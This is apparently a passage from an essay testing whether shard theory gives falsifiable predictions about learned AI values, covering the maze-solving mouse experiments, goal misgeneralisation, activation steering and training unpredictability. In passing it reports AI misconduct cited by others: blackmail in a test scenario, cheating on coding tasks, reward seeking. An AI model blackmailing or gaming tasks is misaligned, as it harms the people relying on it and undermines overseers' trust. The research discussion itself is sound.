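This rules out several results that a reasonable person might have expected:

| Test maze | Agent that aims only for the right | Agent that aims only for red | Agent with both tendencies, as Turner expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No red square | Goes right | Wanders | Goes right |
| Red square in the right half | Goes right and ignores the square | Goes to the square | Goes to the square |
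| Red square nearby on the left | Goes right | Goes to the square | Often goes to the square |

An agent that always went right, or that navigated well only when it could see red, would count against Turner's prediction. So would an agent that failed in any maze unlike those in its training, because he expected competence in several contexts.

The example does not rule out every agent with a single goal. An agent could award one point for reaching the right-hand side and three for reaching a red square, in every maze, and plan to collect the most points. It would match Turner's column of the table. An experimenter could distinguish this agent from a shard-based one by varying details that should not affect the points, such as the layout of distant walls. The agent that maximizes points should weigh going right against reaching red the same way throughout, while a shard-based agent should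 favor red more strongly in mazes that resemble those where red was rewarding. The experimenter could also disable the computations that respond to red and see whether the agent still goes right competently. This test is more direct because Turner's claim was about components inside the network. His group later published predictions about a real maze-solving agent before reporting what they found inside it.

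### Parameters left open

Some of shard theory's claims are much harder to test. The claim that designers can reliably shape an agent's values through its reward schedule amounts to saying that a suitable schedule exists. Popper pointed out that no finite set of observations can refute a claim that something exists. A thousand failed schedules would not show that no schedule works, just as a thousand failed drugs do not show that the common cold has no cure. The claim becomes refutable once someone names the schedule, as Turner did in outline with his proposal for an AI that cares about diamonds. Critics such as Nate Soares then had a specific proposal to criticize.

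Charlie Steiner's *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* lists choices that even a named training schedule leaves open. Designers must choose the situations in the curriculum, the reward signal, and, somehow, when the agent begins to reflect on its own goals and protect them from change. A curriculum of simple situations may teach rules that never refer to people. If the situations get hard too quickly, the agent may settle for rules that are better than nothing but not what anyone intended. Steiner compared this to teaching someone chess by having them play Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and rewarding them for each captured piece. The pupil would learn to capture pieces but keep losing. An agent that reflects too early may lock in crude goals, while one that reflects too late may already have found ways to exploit the reward.

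These open choices weaken any test, because if a schedule produces the wrong values, a defender of the theory can blame the curriculum, the reward or the timing instead of the theory. Turner replied that he had raised many of the same questions, and that values might form so robustly that most choices would work. Steiner asked how anybody would learn this before trying. He added that a process is only ever robust to some range of variation, and that the range of choices designers make depends on how well they understand the problem. He proposed studying which curricula lead to which behaviour in new situations, using moderately complex settings such as Atari games, and building models that predict it.

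The thesis that agentic shards will seize power has a different weakness, which is that it lets shard theory fit both an agent with many conflicting tendencies and an agent with one overriding goal, whose agentic shard has taken over. An agentic shard pursues one goal strategically in all contexts. In Chan's example, a shard for being healthy steers a person away from the candy store, so the candy-shard never activates or gets reinforced. A participant in a later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, was unsure whether the theory describes only the period before an agentic shard takes over or also what follows. Another participant thought that the theory describes current language models fairly well, but does not rule out later systems that maximise a single goal or pursue reward itself.

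Knowing how fast shards' scores change during training would make the thesis testable. Under Chan's toy rule, two shards with equal scores each guide the agent half the time. If reinforcement raises the agentic shard's score by 2 and the other's doesn't change, the other's share falls to about 12%. A rise of 4 brings it down to about 2%. Someone who measured this growth could predict when the weaker shard would stop mattering, and that prediction could prove false.

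The claim that architecture matters little for values can already be tested, and Chan thought existing evidence counted against it. When researchers train small networks on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, the networks learn to represent numbers as rotations at certain frequencies. A one-layer transformer settled on three to five frequencies, while a simpler kind of network with a similar number of weights used up to 50. This shows that two architectures can learn the same task by quite different means, which could matter in situations outside the training data. It does not refute the claim, because neither network has values and the two may give identical answers.

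### The heritability of human values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the most detailed attempt to refute shard theory in October 2022. He took it to be a falsifiable theory of human values and argued that existing data contradicted it. On AXRP, Pope said the human case matters to the programme partly because people want AI systems to match human values but aren't sure what those values are or how they arise. Chan thought shard theory could still be useful for AI if it turned out to be wrong about people, although it would be less credible.

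Miller's target was the assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out largely random and learn their content, with the genome supplying only fairly simple reward circuits. He considered this close to the old view of the mind as a blank slate, and set against it the evidence on heritability. The heritability of a trait is the share of the differences between people in some population that goes with genetic differences between them:

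h² = Var(genetic) / Var(trait)

Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so if both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings,

h² ≈ 2 (r_identical − r_fraternal)

where r is the correlation between twins. If some attitude correlated at 0.60 between identical twins and at 0.40 between fraternal twins, its heritability would be about 0.40.

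Miller cited a 2015 analysis that pooled 2,748 papers on 17,804 human traits, with more than 14 million twin pairs, and found an average heritability of 49%. Political values are about 40% heritable, and moral and religious values are heritable as well. The family a person grew up in typically made little difference. He also argued that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a reward system before birth and experience shaped people from then on. The heritability of general intelligence instead rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and some studies find a similar rise for prosocial behaviour in young children.

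Pope was surprised by the criticism. His own rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory is about how genes affect values and does not strongly predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Turner compared values to mathematical ability, which is heritable, though he doubted that the genome encodes circuits for mathematics. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn.

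Steven Byrnes, whose model of the brain had strongly influenced shard theory, answered the point about heritability rising with age. A girl's inborn reward system might make authoritarian ideas attractive to her, but nobody in her sheltered childhood voices them. Her genes can affect her politics only after she meets such ideas, which she is more likely to have done by adulthood. People with similar reward systems would gradually drift towards similar ways of living, so heritability should rise. Byrnes also thought the inborn reward system was fairly intricate. He guessed that describing it would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants.

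These replies are convincing on the main point. Heritability measures how closely differences between people are associated with differences in their genes, which reveals little about how any one person's values develop. Height is heritable and helps in basketball, so playing basketball is probably heritable too, even without a gene for the game. Twin studies also usually compare people within one culture, so they largely miss the influences that everyone in that culture shares.

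The exchange shows, however, which parts of the theory could prove false. If shard theory is compatible with a heritability of both 0.2 and 0.8, twin studies cannot support it either. Pope's caveat about extreme determinism does rule out some results, such as a complex value that appears fully formed in people who never had any relevant experience. Evidence from neuroscience can bear on the assumption about the cortex, and Miller cited studies in which genes influenced wiring throughout the cortex. Turner answered that genes can affect how an area develops without specifying a circuit for, say, recognising a dog. He also said that if the assumption turned out to be false, he would put less weight on the theory's account of how human values form. This roughly meets Popper's demand that scientists name in advance a result that would count against their view.

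### The same charge against a rival view

Unfalsifiability is a common accusation in debates about AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the company Mechanize, made it against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares take nearly the opposite view from shard theory, holding that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and almost certainly at odds with human ones. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replied that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. They also objected to the argument that an AI's friendly behaviour reveals little about its motives, comparing it to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be plotting to poison the office.

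Some readers objected that they were dismissing everything except empirical evidence. One commenter argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers do produce an early example, sceptics call it artificial. This may be true, but it leaves Yudkowsky and Soares open to the same criticism as shard theory, that present evidence can hardly test their claim.

Barnett and colleagues face a version of the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of AI misconduct, including blackmail in a test scenario, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answered that all this conduct is recognisably human, which fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. But people behave in so many ways that the human-drives theory also rules out very little unless it predicts which human tendencies a given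 training process will bring out. Barnett and colleagues make one bolder claim, that the link between training data and behaviour is close and predictable because training adjusts every weight in the network directly. Whether a method for forecasting values works could depend on whether that claim is true.

The two sides also have different burdens of proof. One method that reliably predicted the values of trained systems would disprove the claim that nobody can predict them, but no number of failed methods would disprove the claim that some method exists. Supporters of the second claim therefore have to produce a method.

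### Unfalsifiable or unfinished

Popper's test is hard to apply to a body of work that is still changing. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's ideas, argued around 1970 that scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one contrary result, and are often right not to. They protect a core of central claims by revising the assumptions around it. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations placed it. Some astronomers also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away what critics have already found. He also thought a young programme deserves some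 patience.

Shard theory's core claim is that values are context-dependent influences formed by past reinforcement, and its founders have revised the assumptions around it several times. Pope added a small built-in rule to account for the salt-starved rats. He and Turner answered Miller by appealing to genetic differences in how people learn. Turner later conceded that pretraining may supply thoughts about reward, which leads to a new prediction. If he is right, a model whose pretraining text never mentions reward should seek reward less than an ordinary model does after the same RL. The built-in rule could also lead to a prediction, since evolution would presumably have supplied such rules only for needs that animals' ancestors often faced. But Pope offered the rule to explain a known result, so it gives the theory little support until someone tests it on another need.

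Theoretical work on shard theory largely stopped before it reached precise predictions. Turner later commented that he had "got stuck and burned out" before getting beyond introductory material. Readers kept telling him they already knew it, and he felt unable to convey many of his intuitions. He also came to think that further theory mattered less than checking whether real systems develop several situational shards, which he had not yet confirmed. When a critic pointed out that the account jumps from simple reflexes to shards that negotiate like rational agents, with little about what happens in between, he agreed that there was a substantial gap.

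So Turner began to rely on experiments, and he changed his advice to other theorists. He urged them to see how well they could predict the results of today's alignment experiments before predicting what a far more intelligent system will do. He argued that a correct theory should produce evidence that can be found now. In December 2024 the wiki entry *Shard Theory* still described a research programme working towards an account of learned values. Turner makes a stronger claim on his website, where he writes that his team's later experiments provided strong evidence that trained agents learn a blend of several goals, each active in certain situations. His main example is a small network that learned to solve mazes.

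## The maze-solving agent: predictions written down before the results

In early 2023, Turner and a group of junior researchers known as Team Shard studied a small maze-solving network that controls a mouse looking for cheese. Another group had trained the network to demonstrate a fault in reinforcement learning. Turner's team recorded forecasts before looking at the results and invited outsiders to do the same.

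### Capable agents with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. One agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys. Its training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned it nothing.

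To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

One definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities of the path an agent takes. The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward function R, averaged over candidate reward functions with prior weights η(R). The second is its probability if the agent is following some fixed rule d that has no aim. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and the first probability is higher on average.

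According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested in 2019 that a navigation task could lead an agent to learn a location instead of the goal found there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by always putting the cheese in the top-right corner during training. When they later put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Hubinger had therefore described this result before the training took place, without shard theory, but only as a possibility and without giving a probability.

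Langosco and colleagues also varied the training by letting the cheese appear anywhere in a square region at the top right of the maze. Larger regions made the mouse more likely to seek cheese throughout the maze, although it relied on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. These comparisons are good evidence that reinforcement history affects what an agent pursues. But the experimenters had no theory to predict how much variety was enough, and learned it by training many agents.

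### Questions asked in advance

Team Shard chose a network that had trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. The network has 3.5 million weights and trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and the network's input is a small image of the whole maze.

Each team member wrote down predictions while working. After the first phase, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, published a questionnaire in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) and asked readers to answer it before the results appeared. He committed to publishing the results whether or not they were impressive. He left the team's own answers for a later post, so most of the numerical forecasts come from readers.

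The readers knew the architecture, the reward and where the cheese had been during training, and had to predict how the trained mouse would behave. This is close to forward prediction but easier, because the training had succeeded and Langosco and colleagues had already shown that such agents often head for the corner. One reader had talked to the team and warned that their answers might be partly spoiled.

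Readers predicted which features of a maze would make the mouse choose the cheese at the decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top-right corner. They gave probabilities that the network had one goal, several goals active in different contexts, or "something else weirder". They also predicted whether the team could make the mouse ignore cheese, or send it to chosen places, by changing numbers inside the network.

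Most people who described the mouse's behaviour expected it to head for the top right but turn aside for cheese that was close enough. One guessed the limit for turning aside might be about five squares. Another expected it to take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes and to go to the top-right region first in very large ones.

### When the mouse went for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing that it would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time.

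They then tested eleven measures, mostly distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square. Three predicted the mouse's choice consistently, and together they gave this formula:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = 1.355 − 1.405 d₁ − 0.577 d₂ − 0.516 d₃

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, d₂ the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ the straight-line distance between those two. Each has a negative weight, so greater distance makes the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. The formula was right in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it, which cuts the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%.

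Whether the mouse went for the cheese depended most on how far the cheese was from the corner. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese in the upper part of the maze, and in another it ignored cheese two squares from its starting point at the bottom left. Shard theorists can explain this by reinforcement history. During training the cheese was always near the corner, so an influence towards cheese should be strongest in mazes where it is still there. By the same reasoning, the team expected that a decision square near the corner would also make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. Their first analysis found the opposite, and a later one attributed that effect to overlap between the measures.

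The prediction that came most clearly from shard theory concerned d₃. Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese mattered after controlling for the number of steps. An agent that only maximised reward, and valued later rewards less, should care only about steps, because it can't walk through walls. An agent whose tendencies are triggered by similarity to past situations might also respond to how near the cheese looks.

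The weight on d₃ was negative, as Turner expected, but the evidence for this effect is weak. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. Leaving out d₃ lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 mazes. Mini and colleagues also fitted the formula to thirteen networks, including the main one, trained with cheese regions from 3×3 to 15×15. The weights on d₁ and d₂ were negative in all thirteen, but the weight on d₃ was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Turner later said he would not have made this effect a headline result.

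Leaving out d₂ also reduced accuracy only slightly, but the team had better evidence that d₂ affected the mouse's choice. When they moved walls to lengthen the path to the cheese, without moving the cheese, the mouse was reliably less likely to turn towards it.

One reader had also predicted from the network's architecture that straight-line distance would matter. The network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring patches of the image. Halfway through the network, cheese in the corner of the image can affect only 25 of the 256 positions in a channel, one of the network's internal maps of the maze. If the effect of distance is real, it may therefore come from the architecture and not from the rewards, which would count against the shard theorists' thesis that architecture matters little.

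### Changing the network from inside

The layer the team studied, about halfway through the network, has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an image), so the layer has 32,768 activations. In eleven of the channels, the team saw high values wherever the cheese was.

Mini and colleagues checked that these channels carry the cheese's location by replacing their activations with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was somewhere else. The channels evidently carry the location, along with some other information.

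The team then set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5, when cheese normally produces about 0.6. The mouse often went to the matching place in the maze. To measure how well this worked, they took the probability of each correct move on the shortest path to the target and calculated the geometric mean:

P_path = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}))^(1/t)

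Here t is the number of moves and π(a | s) is the probability of move a at square s. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the team changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the eleven channels. Real cheese at the target attracted the mouse more strongly than either change, so they had probably missed some parts of the network that respond to cheese. Steering also worked less well for targets far from the path to the top-right corner.

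A second method used the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the same maze, which the team called a cheese vector. Across 100 mazes, subtracting it lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The team first thought the vector represented a general motivation to get cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but adding it had almost no effect. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one spot in the image. A vector from one maze should then work in other mazes with cheese in the same place, and it did when the cheese was within about two squares of that place. Turner made a similar vector that drew the mouse to the top-right corner, and the two vectors worked together.

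### How the forecasts did

The table gives the readers' probabilities for the questions that the published results bear on.

| Question | Readers' probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The team will conclude that the network combines a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part | 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 85% | Yes |
| The network has a single objective that it plans towards | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 80% | No, according to the team |
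| It has several goals active in different contexts | 15%, 20%, 60% | Yes, according to the team |
| It has something weirder than either | 5%, 30%, 70%, 99% | No, according to the team |
| Editing can cut cheese-getting by 90% with little harm to corner-going | 50%, 66%, 70% | Probably yes |
| Editing can cut it by 99% | 25%, 55%, 60% | Probably not |
| Changing 0.01% of activations can steer the mouse to a range of places in three-quarters of mazes | 1%, 10%, 15%, 35%, 40% | Partly |

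All five readers who gave a probability for the first question put more than 50% on the correct answer. Their average Brier score was 0.111, while answering 50% would have scored 0.25. But this is one event, and the team that judged the result also wrote the theory. The third question is nearly the same as the first, yet only one of three readers thought several goals more likely than not. Some of the others preferred "something else weirder", so whether they were wrong depends on how broadly "several goals" is defined.

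The answers to the editing questions are approximate. The fall from 0.81 to 0.03 is 96%, but it measures the first move towards the cheese, and the question was about reaching it. The single change to channel 55 involved 0.003% of the layer's activations, well within the smallest limit in the questionnaire, but the team did not say in what share of mazes it worked.

One reader gave probabilities for ten separate effects of distance, each with the others held constant. The reader's forecasts of 90% for d₁, 73% for d₂ and 70% for d₃ were good. But the reader also gave 92% to the number of steps between the cheese and the top-right square, which had the opposite sign in the joint analysis, and about 80% to two similar measures, neither of which held up. If only d₁, d₂ and d₃ count as real, the Brier score for the ten forecasts is 0.288, worse than answering 50% throughout. The reader correctly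 predicted that closeness to the corner matters, but could not tell which measure of closeness would hold up. Four of these measures were strongly correlated with one another.

Turner considers another forecast from the project his most successful ever. Early on, he gave a 60% chance that simple arithmetic on activations could change a language model's values without further training. He later judged that his own and others' experiments had shown this to be correct. But the forecast was about how easily people can alter a trained network, not which values its training would produce.

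### One goal or several

A single goal of reaching the corner would not explain the results, because the mouse left its path to reach cheese in 71.4% of mazes. Turner also pointed out that reaching the 5×5 region earns no reward by itself in training, because the mouse must still find the cheese.

The possibility that the mouse wanted only cheese is harder to rule out. It practised finding cheese only near the corner, so its skill might fail elsewhere, and long routes offer more chances to go wrong. The experiments with moved walls count against the explanation based on long routes, because the mouse was already less likely to turn towards the cheese at the first move.

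The team itself described a more sophisticated rival explanation. In it, the mouse gains some value on every turn for being near the top right and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such a mouse would have the same preferences in every maze, and it might reproduce the strong effects of d₁ and d₂. The team doubted that the details would fit but did not test them. The effect of d₃ would count against this explanation, but it is the least certain of the three effects.

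The edits don't settle the matter either. A commenter asked why channel 55 should be considered part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Changing that belief would redirect the mouse even if it had only one goal. Grietzer also explains the cheese vector in terms of perception.

The team had also expected two goals, but two did not explain all of the mouse's behaviour. In several mazes it settled well below the top-right corner. The researchers first dismissed these cases as exceptions, then concluded that the network had more than two shards. That may be correct, but critics of the theory had objected to this freedom to add shards after seeing the behaviour.

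### A bet on a stronger agent

In the comments on the team's statistical analysis, a reader argued that the mouse was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents. The reader predicted that as agents improve, it will become simpler and more accurate to describe them as pursuing one goal than as collections of shards. Turner replied that the network was already larger than the task required, since one with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training.

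The reader proposed testing this with DreamerV3, an RL algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. The reader thought that DreamerV3, trained on the same mazes, would learn faster and reach displaced cheese more often than the 69% the team had first reported. Turner agreed that it would learn faster, but said he would be somewhat surprised if it reached the cheese more than 90% of the time and very surprised by more than 99%. The reader offered to bet at even odds on more than 90% and at odds implying a 20% chance on more than 99%, and suggested a small bounty for anyone who ran the experiment. Nobody in the thread took the bet or reported a result, and the experiment seems never to have been run.

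The two also disagreed about how changes to training would affect the mouse's goals. The reader expected that letting the cheese appear in both the top-right and bottom-right corners would produce a mouse that nearly always found it. Turner expected that many small changes like this would leave the mixture of goals in place, though he thought 25 squares scattered around the maze might produce a general cheese-seeker. These were predictions about experiments not yet run, so training the agents would have shown who was right.

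### Later work on mazes and coins

A participant in an AI alignment course later studied the same network in mazes with no walls. Without cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only when it was near an edge or corner. Adding cheese changed the mouse's movements mainly near the cheese, and the effect on the network's activations had largely faded about four squares away along the diagonal. This is close to the five-square limit that one reader had guessed, although Mini and colleagues had found that the effect of distance was smooth, with no threshold. The participant had also predicted that the network's later layers would not encode distant cheese, but simple classifiers detected the cheese with near-perfect accuracy from almost every layer, and with 90% accuracy from the output. So the network encodes the cheese even at a distance but acts on it mostly at close range, as shard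 theorists would expect. The study covered one network in very unusual mazes and did not test what causes the behaviour.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* traced the fault to the last convolutional layer, where many channels indicate a direction to move in. These directions lead to the cheese when it is in its training region, but often lead to the top right when it is elsewhere. Two competing goals could cause this, but so could a single route-finding mechanism that fails on unfamiliar mazes.

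Other researchers have reproduced the misgeneralisation more than they have tested the shard interpretation. The trained agent in *CoinRun* (2023) again ignored the coin. It did only 3.63% better than a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves, so a "goal" of going right may be little more than a habit. Langosco and colleagues had also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) revisited this experiment using 5×5 mazes without dead ends, with the objects redesigned to remove other differences between them. Even there, calling the result a wrong goal assumes the designer meant "line" and not "yellow", since the training rewarded both equally.

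*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilt the cheese maze in new code to test a training method meant to prevent goal misgeneralization. The new version has an adjustable probability, α, that an edited maze will have its cheese in a random place instead of the corner. With a setting like this, a forecaster could write down a prediction of how often a mouse trained with a given α will ignore displaced cheese, then train several mice to check it.

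## Whether the outcome of training can be predicted at all

The readers who answered Team Shard's questionnaire assumed that a mouse's behaviour follows from its training in some regular way. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this holds for a mature AI, and Chan worried that training might be chaotic. People who call training unpredictable can mean three things, each of which would rule out a different kind of forecast.

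### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Small changes in training may have large effects. If a new seed or a reshuffled dataset can turn a candid model into a flattering one, nobody can confidently forecast the result of a single run. It is still possible to forecast how likely each result is, as with a roll of dice.

Running the training may also be the quickest way to learn its result. Repeating a run with the same seed, data and software normally reproduces the same network, so the result is in a sense fixed when the run starts. But if working out that result takes as much computation as the run itself, forward prediction has no practical use, and inverse design becomes trial and error.

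A forecaster may also not know the inputs to training. Outsiders rarely have a company's training data, and the history of an RL run doesn't exist until the system has acted. Even a developer with trillions of tokens of text can't read them all. A forecaster who doesn't know the inputs can't say flatly that "this model will be candid", but can still make a conditional prediction, such as "a model trained on this dataset will be candid with probability 0.7". Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset largely avoids the problem.

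The difficulties are worse in combination. Sensitivity to the seed would not prevent prediction if a quick and exact method existed, because developers choose the seed and could check beforehand what outcome it would produce. Without such a method, the seed's effect is as unpredictable as chance, even though the seed itself is known.

### One model, trained a hundred times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to measure the effect of chance. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs began from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples.

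On new examples of the familiar kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs they would get wrong if they assumed that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." When the subject and object were swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

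This difference should worry anyone who hopes to forecast values, because the ordinary test did not reveal it. But the runs were reasonably consistent on five of the unfamiliar test's six main categories, often because they all failed. For instance, given passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers," all 100 models wrongly inferred the reverse, "The senators helped the managers," at least 96% of the time. A forecaster who had seen a few runs could safely have predicted this mistake for the rest.

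McCoy and colleagues think the loss has many low points that fit the training data about equally well, so which one a run reaches depends on chance. To reduce this variation, they suggest using networks with stronger built-in biases towards some solutions, and training data that covers more kinds of sentence. They also guess that the models would vary even more if each run repeated BERT's pretraining, which would have taken far more computation to test.

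The variation also has some structure. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later grouped the 100 models in two ways, by their accuracy on the shortcut sentences and by which basin of the loss they lay in (a region of low loss separated from others by higher loss). Both ways gave essentially the same groups. One group had learned to use grammar, and the other relied on something close to a list of the words. If that is right, a forecast for this training process would mainly need to give the odds of these two outcomes.

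Larger models can vary more between training runs than smaller ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Some of this spread comes from the particular questions in the test. Without that part, the estimated standard deviations are 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the larger model's true error rate had about 100 times the variance. The result covers one task and two models, both tiny by current standards, so we can't infer from it how much the values of a current language model would vary.

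Seeds can also change how a network works without changing what it does. Chan gave the example of four small transformers that use rotations to do modular addition. They were trained on the same data with the same settings. Every update used the whole dataset, so the order of examples had no effect and only the random starting weights differed. Three of the networks settled on four main rotation frequencies and one settled on three, and the frequencies also differed between networks.

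Predicting a network's values is more like the problem with BERT than the problem with addition, because values show in choices between conflicting aims, and training data often do not determine some of those choices.

### Training as a computer

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a result that seems to rule out any general shortcut for predicting the outcome of training. Suppose an efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, can learn a class of functions from labelled examples to a certain accuracy. Then stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses only one or a few examples for each update, can train some network of manageable size to practically the same accuracy, given suitable starting weights. Choosing those weights doesn't require knowing which function in the class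 the network will have to learn.

In the proof, parts of the network serve as memory and others do calculations, so that training on one example after another carries out the steps of the chosen algorithm. Gradient descent on such a network is a general-purpose computer whose program is in the starting weights. A fast way to predict the result of training for every possible network would therefore also be a fast way to predict the result of every efficient learning algorithm. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think no such universal speed-up exists.

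*On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) gives a more direct result. It considers a simple classifier whose weights all start at zero and which trains repeatedly on a fixed list of examples in the same order. The paper proves that determining whether the classifier's first weight will ever become positive is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. One such problem is working out which player can force a win in a generalised version of chess. Hardly anyone believes that an efficient method exists for all of these problems.

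The construction uses a weight of +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value not yet computed. Short groups of training examples act as logic gates that set one weight according to others. A full pass through the list of examples runs a circuit once, and the next pass runs it again on its own output. With only 50 true-or-false values, the circuit could pass through about 10¹⁵ states before it reached the state in question. The result also holds for neural networks with one hidden layer.

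These theorems show that no method can be both fast and correct for every network, dataset and order of examples, but not that any training run people actually carry out is hard to predict. Chatziafratis and colleagues chose the examples and their order adversarially, and asked about a fine detail. In the same classifier, the weights as a whole approach a single point that the data determine, so a rough prediction of the weights would be easy even when predicting that detail is infeasible.

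Abbe and Sandon's network is also very unlike an ordinary one. It needs carefully chosen starting weights, and their result fails for gradient descent on large batches with a little noise. In the parity problem, for example, the network must learn whether the number of minus signs in some unknown subset of its inputs is odd or even. SGD on their network can learn this, but noisy gradient descent that averages over all the examples can't, because the examples' contributions to the gradient nearly cancel.

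In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) then asked what ordinary networks can learn. Many networks with standard random starting weights treat all their inputs alike, so swapping two inputs throughout the data doesn't change the probability of any result. A network that can learn one function must therefore also be able to learn every version of it with the inputs reordered. If those versions have little in common, no small change in the weights improves the fit to many of them at once, so training makes almost no progress.

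From this argument they derived a rule for fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Suppose the inputs are all +1 or −1. Noisy gradient descent can do noticeably better than guessing if and only if the target correlates noticeably with the product of some small group of inputs, or of nearly all of them. With 100 inputs, such a network could make progress on the product of inputs 3 and 17, but not on the product of 50 of them. Adding layers doesn't help. This is a modest example of the kind of forecast shard theorists want, which uses the architecture, the starting weights and the data to predict what training can produce, without running the training.

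Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones. A pretrained language model treats its inputs very differently from one another, so the argument from symmetry doesn't apply to it. It may be closer to Abbe and Sandon's special starting point than a randomly initialized network is, but their theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary pretraining produces anything like their construction.

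The theorem counts against a strong reading of shard theory, on which architecture matters little for the values any network acquires. If starting weights and architecture can encode any learning algorithm, the same data can lead to almost any result in some network. The claim can therefore hold only for the kinds of networks engineers normally build.

### The case for a theory

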